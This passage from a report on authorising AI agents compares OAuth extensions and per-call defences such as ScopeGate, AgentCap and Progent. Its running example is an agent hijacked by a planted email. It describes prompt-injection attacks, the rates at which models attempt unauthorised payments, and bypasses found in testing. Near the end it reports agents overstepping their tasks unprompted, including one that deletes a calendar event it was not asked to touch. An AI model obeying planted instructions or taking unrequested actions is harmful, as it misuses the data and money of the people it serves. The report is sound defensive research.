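|---|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues | A delegation she signs herself | Maya, the agent and the delegation | Users, identity providers and services | Research proposal |
| Nagabhushanaradhya (OIDC-A) | A delegation to the agent | Maya, the agent, its model and maker, and any earlier delegations | Agent makers, identity providers and services | One author's proposal |
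| Senarath (`requested_agent`) | A named agent, if the server shows the page | Maya, the application and the agent | Authorisation servers and applications | Expired in February 2026 |
| Parecki and colleagues (ID-JAG) | Nothing at the outside service | Maya and the application, with the agent optional | Identity providers, applications and outside authorisation servers | IETF working-group draft |

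Internet-Drafts last at most six months unless someone issues a new version. The ID-JAG version of 21 May 2026 was set to expire on 22 November, but companies had begun using the draft well before then.

### When the employer consents for everyone

MCP's enterprise-managed authorisation extension uses ID-JAG to connect employees to MCP servers. Parecki (2025) proposed the extension that June in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*, and the project declared it stable on 18 June 2026. An administrator approves a server once, and employees get access according to their existing groups and roles, so the connection is already there when Maya first signs in to the agent.

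Okta, where Parecki works, was the first identity provider to support it. Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's VS Code also support it. The Model Context Protocol announcement lists Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase among the first companies with compatible servers, though Atlassian describes its support as a private beta.

The announcement gives three reasons for the change. New employees had to connect each service separately, security teams couldn't apply one policy or see a complete record, and people could connect personal accounts to work tools by mistake. In *Agentgateway now supports ID-JAG and MCP Enterprise Managed Auth*, Posta, Pathan and Kobler go further, calling individual user consent "the wrong model" for a company. They work for Okta and solo.io, which have an interest in central control, but their argument is reasonable for records that belong to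 the employer. Maya, for example, may not be the right person to decide whether an outside company should receive her team's shift data.

Central approval also removes the step that attackers exploited at Square and in the MCP proxies. A stranger can register a client called "Staff Agent", but the client can't get an ID-JAG unless the administrator has approved it. This protection works only if the service turns off the ordinary sign-in route for the company's staff. Otherwise, an attacker can still send Maya a link to the old consent page.

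The drawback is that one bad decision now affects everyone. If the administrator approves a careless MCP server or too broad a scope, Maya sees no page where she can refuse. Under the old arrangement, many of the company's 250 managers might never have connected the scheduling service. The announcement presents this as a problem, because the effort of authorising each tool "keeps most of them switched off". But a stranger's email can't make the agent use a tool that nobody has connected. After central approval, an email to any of the 250 managers may reach an agent with the tool available.

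For work accounts, the central model still seems better than pages that employees approve without reading. The company could reduce its drawbacks by showing Maya which tools the agent can use, letting her switch them off, and starting with read-only scopes. Personal accounts are different because no employer is entitled to decide for the user. Carleton also favours individual consent for consumer applications because it gives people control over what reaches their data.

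Otsuka and colleagues warn that if employees find central control too restrictive, they may run useful agents that lack company credentials through unapproved channels, where the company has no logs and can't enforce its rules.

InfoQ (2026) reports that the extension determines which servers a user's client may connect to and with what scopes, but doesn't inspect what the agent does after it has a token. Even with a sound policy, companies still need separate controls on individual actions.

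### Consent fatigue, sub-agents and shared agents

South's paper for the OpenID Foundation explains why asking the user about every action isn't a workable alternative. Suppose a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it attracts the most clicks. The agent may make hundreds of calls within seconds to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds. If each call requires the analyst's approval, the analyst will soon approve requests without reading them, which the paper calls consent fatigue.

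It recommends that users or administrators set limits in advance, such as a maximum budget, and that software enforce them. Only unusual or risky requests would go to a person. A standard called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) can send such a request to the user's phone, so the user doesn't need a browser open. Maya's overnight job could pause one sensitive step until she replied and carry on with the rest.

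CIBA lets the client include a message describing the action. If the model writes this message, a stranger's email may influence both the action and the explanation Maya sees. Ordinary software should therefore write the message, using the actual recipient and record numbers. The number of questions Maya must answer is still a problem, and Otsuka and colleagues doubt that CIBA can keep pace with agents that act mostly on their own.

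Maya's agent might ask a sub-agent to collect leave dates, and that sub-agent might ask another to read calendars. Each should receive less authority than the one before, and the last service should be able to trace the request back to Maya. The company's authorisation server can issue a narrower token at every step, or the company can use tokens that an agent can narrow by itself. With the second method, the server may have no record of some narrowed tokens, so cancelling Maya's original permission may not revoke them all.

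Revocation may arrive late, and an agent can do a great deal in one minute, so South suggests limiting how many operations a token allows as well as how long it lasts. If Maya's agent gives the second agent a token for five record reads, the second agent can use it to read at most five of her 40 records, even if hijacked.

The third problem arises when an agent answers several people at once. South describes a chief financial officer who lets an agent answer questions in a company chat channel. The agent can look up salaries because the officer can, and may then post them for everyone in the channel to read. The salary system receives a valid request made on the officer's behalf, with no information about who will read the reply.

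For a group of n people, the agent should reveal only what all of them may read:

shared rights = U₁ ∩ U₂ ∩ … ∩ Uₙ.

If Maya shares a channel with someone from the personnel office who may read all 10,000 records, the records both may read are Maya's 40. If a manager with a completely different team joins, there are no records all three may read. An ordinary access token names one user in `sub`, so it can't express this calculation. South found no popular protocol that supports shared agents. More detailed access rules could help, but the software would also have to track changes in the channel's membership and account for new members who can read old messages.

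### Extending OAuth or starting again

South's OpenID Foundation paper argues for building on existing standards. It finds that OAuth works well when an agent acts within one organisation while the user is present, but less well when the agent works alone, crosses organisations or serves several users. The proposed extensions address some of these harder cases. ID-JAG lets two companies use their existing sign-in arrangements, which helps explain why software makers adopted it before the IETF finished the standard.

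Otsuka and colleagues take the opposite view in their April 2026 survey, arguing that identity systems for agents must be "designed from first principles". OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from the user to a client, but agents may act hours later and pass work through several other agents. They add that identity itself is different for agents, because someone can copy an agent and run hundreds of instances with the same credential, and the same agent may respond differently to the same input.

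The objection about the user's presence is only partly convincing. As South and colleagues pointed out, OAuth's designers intended access to continue while the user was away, and refresh tokens make this possible. The difficulty comes when the agent needs a permission that Maya hasn't already given.

The survey is more reliable on long chains, where it finds that no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised a particular action after three or four handovers. Neither RFC 8693 nor ID-JAG solves this problem, though Zhu and colleagues are trying to solve it with OAuth extensions.

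The survey's most fundamental objection is that identity checks don't verify intent. An agent can present genuine credentials, pass every cryptographic check and still follow an attacker's instructions. This is true, but it doesn't favour a new identity system over OAuth, because a system built from scratch could also verify the agent perfectly and fail to detect that an email had changed its goal. Identity standards can improve the records of who delegated what, but other controls have to deal with malicious instructions.

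The US government has begun work on the same questions. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper through its cybersecurity centre in February 2026. The paper covers agent authentication, authorisation, reliable records of who did what, prompt injection and governance, but does not include implementation instructions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched a separate initiative the same month to develop standards that let different agent systems work together.

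Singapore's cybersecurity agency gave more specific guidance in an October 2025 addendum on securing agents. It called for a registry of trusted agents and short-lived OAuth or OpenID Connect tokens, and ruled out passing privileges between agents without explicit authorisation. This approach extends existing protocols.

### What the agent's name proves

If each agent has its own name, an investigator can tell whether the leave-letter agent or the expenses agent opened record 212. The company can also bar one agent from disciplinary files, give another a lower limit, and disable either without interrupting the other.

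These benefits depend on each agent having its own credential and on the company knowing that the agent exists. Figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues suggest that many companies don't know about all their agents. Organisations reported 82% confidence in their ability to govern agents, but on average they monitored or secured only 47.1% of those they had deployed.

Naming the agent in the token doesn't prevent the attack through the stranger's email either, because the named agent is the one that follows the email's instructions. A `delegation_purpose` of "write leave letters" might help an investigator notice that something was wrong, but the personnel system can't use that phrase to determine whether a letter requires a particular record.

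Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, comes closer to recording what a user wanted. The user's instruction becomes a signed "Intent Mandate". Once the agent has found something to buy, the user signs a "Cart Mandate" for that purchase. The second signature is evidence about a particular action, but obtaining it means asking the user again. For purchases authorised in advance, the agent can create the Cart Mandate itself if the user's conditions are met. The record then shows that the purchase was within the user's limits, but not that the user chose it.

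## 2026: audits of agent frameworks, and checks on each call

A mandate's spending limit applies to the values in one purchase, such as the payee and the price. Frameworks for building agents don't usually check such values. They let a developer choose which tools an agent has, such as `get_record` and `send_email`, and then run the calls that the model writes. An agent with `send_email` can therefore write to anyone. Per-call authorisation adds a check, made outside the model, on whether each call may go ahead with its actual values. It could let Maya's agent write to her team and refuse a stranger's address.

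Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, uses "capability gating" to mean the developer's choice of which tools the model can use. The term has little to do with Hardy's capabilities, which combine the name of a resource with the right to use it. In capability gating, these come from different sources, because the developer grants the right to use a payment tool and the model supplies the account number.

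### What the frameworks check

In June 2026 Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, published an audit of the public source code of three toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. All three limited which tools an agent had, but by default none checked the model's argument values against a policy and refused the call if they didn't match.

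LangChain takes a tool's name from the model's output, finds the tool and runs it with the model's arguments. It usually checks that each argument has the right type, but an attacker's account number is as valid a string as the merchant's. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but these aren't a reliable way to block it. LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists, then passes on the arguments. Stripe's toolkit has a list of permitted actions and supports restricted API keys, but within those limits it forwards any amount, currency and customer the model supplies. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote MCP server, which may make further checks.

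To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic built a LangChain tool that changes a merchant's payout account in a mock payment system. LangChain received a fixed model output containing a call to change the payout account to the attacker's, and ran the call.

The audit doesn't class this as a vulnerability, which is fair, since a general-purpose framework can't determine which accounts belong to a merchant. But the framework could block a payment tool until the developer has written a rule for it. At present, if the developer forgets the rule, the agent still runs and the framework gives no warning.

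### How often models attempt the call

A missing check matters only if models write harmful calls. Mellafe Zuvic reports a companion test of 27 models in which planted text presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials, and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%. The tests ran in a sandbox that blocked every real effect, so no money or secrets left it.

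Rates varied widely among the models behind these averages. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the action every time, while a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Both groups included models with high rates, and the comparison has no confidence interval. The models in the cheaper group would be cheap enough for high-volume work, but the test doesn't show which models companies use.

The wording of the attack also made a large difference. In a separate set of paired tests, Gemma 3 12B ignored every crude instruction but attempted the action in 57.1% of trials when the text tied the action to the task. Mistral Large's rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9%. A company that tried only crude attacks on its agent could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent was safe.

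### ScopeGate's checks, in order

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools. It makes these checks on each call:

1. **Scope:** the policy must list the tool.
2. **Authorisation:** each restricted argument must have a value on its list, for example one of the merchant's verified accounts.
3. **Money:** an amount must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
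4. **Idempotency:** for actions that could do harm if repeated, the surrounding software must supply a key that identifies the operation, so that a later system can recognise a duplicate.
5. **Default refusal:** ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed every check, and treats any error as a refusal.

The decision doesn't involve a model. When ScopeGate received the same payout call that LangChain had run, it rejected the call at the second check because the attacker's account wasn't on the list.

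The program allowed none of 48 handwritten attempts to bypass it, which included invisible characters, lookalike letters and unusual numeric values. One of these attempts had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted any amount that did not test as greater than the ceiling. That version accepted NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for an undefined result, because testing whether NaN is greater than any number returns false.

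In a second test, a GLM-5.2 model acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received ScopeGate's reason after each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, all of which failed. Of the other 11 calls, nine were malformed and two were harmless and went through. ScopeGate also allowed all ten harmless calls in a separate control test.

The zeros are not very surprising, because a program that checks accounts against a fixed list should refuse any account not on the list. The tests are mainly useful for finding coding errors like the one with NaN. Ten harmless calls are too few to show whether a company could write lists that fit its ordinary business.

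Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured the effect of such a check separately from the model's behaviour. The experiment used five small models and 128 invented scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. After a model had read the planted text, the software recorded its next request and submitted it unchanged under different kinds of token. The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. With a broad token, 1,649 of these ran and the rest failed for other reasons. With a token limited to the task's actions and resources, none of them ran, and the service refused no legitimate request.

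Tying the narrow token to a key with DPoP, or moving the decision to a separate policy program, had no further effect on harmful calls. Hagverdiyev acknowledges that zero harmful calls is the expected result when a service enforces a correct limit. The models remained just as easy to mislead. After a refusal, they did something harmless in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, but the experiment didn't check whether they finished the user's task correctly.

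### Agents that pass work to other agents

A check on one agent's calls doesn't settle how much authority the agent should hand to a helper. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) analyse this problem in *Delegation Without Trust*, published on 31 August. They work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product for controlling agents that is based on the principles they recommend.

Their standard is strict: even if an attacker controls everything a model writes, the agent must not exceed the authority someone delegated to it. They consider four threats:

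- An attacker turns an agent into a confused deputy.
- A thief copies a token and uses it elsewhere.
- Planted text leads an agent to obtain or use permissions beyond its task.
- An attacker takes over a sub-agent that has more authority than it needs.

They derive eight requirements from these. The table combines their ratings of existing standards and of MCP's defaults. SPIFFE is a standard that gives each running program its own cryptographic identity. Macaroons and Biscuit are tokens whose permissions the holder can narrow.

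| Requirement | Standards that can meet it fully | MCP by default |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each delegation to a person | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit | Partly |
| Let each delegation only narrow authority | Macaroons, Biscuit | No |
| Tie credentials to their holder | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | Partly |
| Issue short-lived credentials | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP | Yes |
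| Replace keys automatically | SPIFFE | Partly |
| Make revocation take effect promptly | None | Partly |
| Keep a complete, tamper-evident log | None | No |
| Make decisions outside the model | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit | Partly |

The agent frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements by default and were open to all four threats. MCP offered partial protection against stolen tokens and was open to the other three threats. Dantuluri and Sundi ran a scripted agent in LangGraph, but only inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and only read MCP's specification. Their finding on LangGraph agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's.

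Some of the ratings are debatable. The paper rates MCP once as a framework and once as a standard, and the two sets of ratings differ on replacing keys, revocation and logging. It also gives token exchange the top rating for tracing a delegation, although RFC 8693 lets an authorisation server leave out the actor. The finding that no single standard covers the whole list doesn't depend on these ratings.

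Dantuluri and Sundi then built a broker, a program that every delegation and tool call must pass through. When one agent gives work to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token, limited to the smaller task and tied to the recipient's identity. It checks that token at each call and logs the chain of delegations.

They tested it in a simulated company with 8,100 possible actions, each a pairing of a tool with a resource. In each of 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised sub-agent with a shared, unrestricted credential could perform all 8,100. With the broker, it could perform only the actions in its assigned task, a mean of 1.5. That mean would be the same if the company had a million possible actions.

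The experiment shows that the broker enforces a narrow assignment. The simulation supplied that assignment, so nobody had to work out from a request like Maya's which one or two actions a helper would need, and no live model took part. The broker stops a confused deputy only when the misuse falls outside the delegated task. It refused 11 direct attacks and 200,000 forged tokens, but a thief who could also present the victim's program identity could use a stolen token. Each decision took about 2.6 millionths of a second. The code isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

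### Tokens that only get narrower

With ordinary OAuth, an agent has to ask the authorisation server for another token before it can give a helper less access than it has. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identity, lists this among OAuth's limitations. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) had already described a token whose holder can add restrictions without contacting anyone.

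A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code from which nobody can recover the key. Suppose the personnel system has a secret key K and issues Maya's portal a macaroon for her records. The portal adds two restrictions before passing it to the agent:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "record = 212")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "action = read")

The agent receives the identifier, the restrictions and s₂. It can add a third restriction by using s₂ as the next key. It can't remove the second restriction without s₁, which it can't calculate from s₂. When the agent presents the token, the personnel system recalculates the chain from K and checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

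Only a service that holds the secret key K can verify a macaroon. Biscuit, a newer design hosted by the Eclipse Foundation, uses public-key signatures, so any service with the public key can verify a token. Biscuit expresses restrictions in a small logic language. The holder of either kind of token can create a more restricted version offline. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests using either kind for long chains of agents, where each agent could add a restriction before passing the token on.

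The token has to be narrowed before it reaches the agent that might be misled. If Maya's agent receives the unrestricted macaroon and makes a narrower copy for itself, it still has the original, and a hostile email can trick it into using that.

### From 40 records to one

Suppose Maya opens record 212 in the staff portal and clicks a button to request a leave letter. The portal is ordinary software and gets the record number from her click. It can therefore obtain a token for the agent with these limits:

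```
{
  "sub": "maya-7291",
  "act": {"sub": "staff-agent"},
  "aud": "hr.example",
  "action": "read",
  "resource": "records/212",
  "calls": 1,
  "exp": 1796634660
}
```

Maya's own rights still cover 40 records, and the company's general limits on the agent still cover 10,000. The token now covers only record 212, so the intersection U ∩ S ∩ A contains only that record. If a stranger's email causes the agent to request the other 39, the personnel system rejects the request.

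| What the agent has when it reads the hostile email | Records within reach |
|---|---|
| Its own account | 10,000 |
| A token for Maya with the scope `records.read` | 40 |
| A token for Maya to read record 212 | 1 |
| No personnel token, because Maya asked only for a summary of her mail | 0 |

If a stranger emails all 250 managers while the agent is writing one letter for each, the stranger can now reach at most 250 records, one per manager, compared with 10,000 before.

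The button makes this example easy. If Maya instead asks for letters to everyone whose leave she approved this week, the portal doesn't have the record numbers when the agent starts. It could issue a token for all 40 records, or the agent could get access to each record as it finds the name. The second option requires a check that each name came from the leave system and not from a stranger's email.

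### AgentCap: a token for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that checks where the values in a call came from. A policy engine issues a token for each approved call, and a gateway verifies the token before the call reaches an MCP server. The model must attach a purpose from a fixed list to every call. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money works once and expires after 30 seconds.

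Before issuing a token, the engine makes seven checks:

- The agent is not suspended.
- The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
- Protected arguments, such as a payment's recipient, have support from a trusted source.
- The policy permits the stated purpose for this tool.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent has already obtained any permissions that must come first.
- The new permission wouldn't complete a forbidden combination.

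For the third check, the policy's author marks the user's request and certain data fields as trusted, and free text such as the body of an email as untrusted. The engine rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted text. This is simpler than the origin tracking that Rajani and colleagues described, because it checks where a value appears but doesn't track what influenced the model to choose it. If Maya's request mentions two employees, a hostile email can still cause the model to pick the wrong one.

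An agent can delegate a token to another agent within the same session. The delegated token must keep the same action and resource, can't allow more calls or last longer than the original, and must allow fewer further delegations.

Refused calls lower the agent's trust score. With the default settings it starts at 0.8 and loses 30% after each anomaly, so after three it stands at

0.8 × 0.7³ = 0.274,

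which is low enough for AgentCap to suspend the agent. This contains an agent that keeps probing for gaps, but a stranger could also use it to disable Maya's agent by sending emails that provoke three refusals.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. The last column gives the net fall in tasks completed when there was no attack:

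| Test and model | Successful attacks, without and with AgentCap | Tasks completed under attack, without and with | Fewer tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% | 3 of 97 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0% | 75.68%, 75.04% | 7 of 97 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 69.92% | 2 of 51 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0% | 72.96%, 69.92% | 1 of 51 |

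The downside is modest, although it was measured in only a single run of each test. The researchers also wrote the policies with the benchmark's task descriptions in front of them, an advantage a company wouldn't have, though they didn't change the policies during the tests. They haven't yet tested the defence against attackers who adapt to it.

Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o aimed only to change the agent's reply, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a value from a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. In those cases the gateway enforced the policy correctly, but the policy was incomplete.

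### Letting a model write the policy

Someone has to write the rules that these systems enforce, and *NOMOS* (2026) observes that writing them by hand makes the policy engineer the bottleneck instead of the model. An engineer can list a merchant's accounts once, but can't write a new policy for each of Maya's requests.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) lets the user grant permissions that each pair an action with a resource, such as reading the calendar for 15 October 2026. A program refuses any call that the user's current permissions don't cover. The system works for agents that use web pages and for those that call tools. Its evaluation consists of case studies, including a flight booking, and doesn't measure resistance to attacks. In Maya's case, a permission could be "read record 212", but she would have to grant it before the agent could begin.

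In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model reads the user's request and the list of tools, then writes rules for the tools and arguments that the task needs. The model may propose changes to the rules as the agent gets more information. A solver, a program that reasons about logical formulas, compares the old and new rules. The change takes effect automatically unless the new rules allow a call that the old ones did not, in which case it needs approval.

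Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it, even when the software approved every expansion. The first set of rules alone reduced the rate to 2.5%. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the rules and every expansion. Only 6% of changes needed approval.

Shi and colleagues found little loss of completed tasks, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found a larger loss when they ran Progent on all 97 AgentDojo tasks. Without an attack, the agent completed 66 tasks with Progent and 76 with AgentCap, against 79 with neither. They explain that Progent's model often restricted arguments to values it had predicted, which blocked legitimate calls. They were comparing Progent with their own system, AgentCap, and part of the difference probably arose because a model wrote Progent's rules during the task, while people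 wrote AgentCap's rules after reading all the tasks.

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose a system called PAuth that has each service work out which calls to expect. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance exceeds $1,000:

1. The user signs the request, and Citi and Chase each receive a copy.
2. A model at each bank translates the request into simple code. Ordinary software extracts the expected calls from that code.
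3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope" that also records how it produced the number.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay $300 and includes the envelope.
5. Chase verifies Citi's signature, calculates 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300 and makes the payment.

If planted text changes the amount to $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user before continuing. Similarly, for the leave letters, the leave system could sign the list of employees whose leave Maya had approved, and the personnel system would release only those employees' records.

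PAuth let all 100 tasks through without interrupting the user when the researchers had spelled out every detail. With the tasks' original wording, it let 71 through. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to something the services couldn't read in advance, such as instructions in a file, so the user had to decide. The paper reports that PAuth "blocked" all 634 unauthorised calls, but this means only that the user was asked about each one, so a user who approves without reading would let the call through.

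The translation cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task, depending on the model, and each service has to pay for it separately. The services also see the text of the user's request, which they wouldn't under OAuth. Maya might not want an outside scheduling company to read why an employee needs leave.

### Rules that are missing or wrong

Mellafe Zuvic would allow none of this, arguing that no part of a policy should come from a model's output, even if the model wrote it in advance. Otherwise, an injection that changes a call could also change the rule used to check it.

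That danger is real when the model has read untrusted text, but much smaller when it has read only Maya's request. *ToolFence* (2026) has a separate model write the policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions, before the agent opens any outside content. The descriptions also have to come from the company. Rashidi's survey notes that a hostile MCP server can hide instructions in a tool's description, and the policy-writing model would read those instructions too.

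Progent's later policy changes are riskier, because the model that proposes them may have read the stranger's email. The solver can detect that a proposal adds `send_email`, but not whether Maya's task requires it. The decision then goes to an automatic setting or to a person, who may have consent fatigue.

*ActGov* (2026) uses a model to draft rules and to revise them after attacks get through or legitimate tasks fail. Ordinary software makes the final decision, but during the task a model also sorts some of the context into categories that the rules use. An attacker who misled that model could cause a sound rule to be applied to false information.

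People also make mistakes when they write policies. Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that developers had published on GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Lists of permitted values are safer because a missing entry blocks a legitimate call, but a developer under pressure can fix that by permitting everything. Rashidi found that every enforcement system in the survey was designed on the assumption that its policy was correct, and that none came with a study of how often people write incorrect policies.

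Predictable software doesn't solve this. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which uses formal rules, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness" and recommends testing policies with scenarios that someone else has written. *Agenra* (2026) similarly notes that its monitor has a formally verified core but can't enforce a rule that the policy lacks.

### A permitted call that does harm

Even a correct policy may permit a harmful call. Suppose a policy lets the agent read an employee's record, number 212, once and send that employee one letter. An email in Maya's inbox falsely states that the employee's leave has been cut from three weeks to one, and the agent puts the wrong dates in the letter. The policy allows this because the record, action, recipient and number of calls are all within its rules.

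The company could protect the dates by requiring them to match the leave system. But a letter also contains ordinary sentences, and planted text could make the agent add a confidential remark from the record or a false reason for the decision. A list of permitted values can't cover every sentence the agent might write.

Whether a call is harmful can depend on earlier calls. In one of Hagverdiyev's pilot tests, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice. Each payment satisfied the fixed limit on action and resource, so the service needed a record of the first to refuse the second. AgentCap's limit on the number of calls addresses this, provided the limit is set correctly.

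An attacker may also influence a choice that the user has left to the agent. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not cover such attacks, and give the example of a seller who tricks an agent into choosing the seller's product over other valid ones. If Maya lets the agent choose any hotel below a certain price, a malicious review can steer it to an expensive hotel within that limit.

Agents can also overstep without an attacker. Rashidi describes an experiment in which Claude Code took unrequested actions in 0.0% of runs when the prompt stated the limits of the task, and in 17.1% without that statement. Narrow tokens would block any such action that needed a permission they didn't grant, but others could still get through. In an example from Sharma and Grossman, a user asks an agent to find room for a meeting, and it deletes an existing event. AC4A allows the deletion if the user has given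 the agent permission to change that day's calendar.
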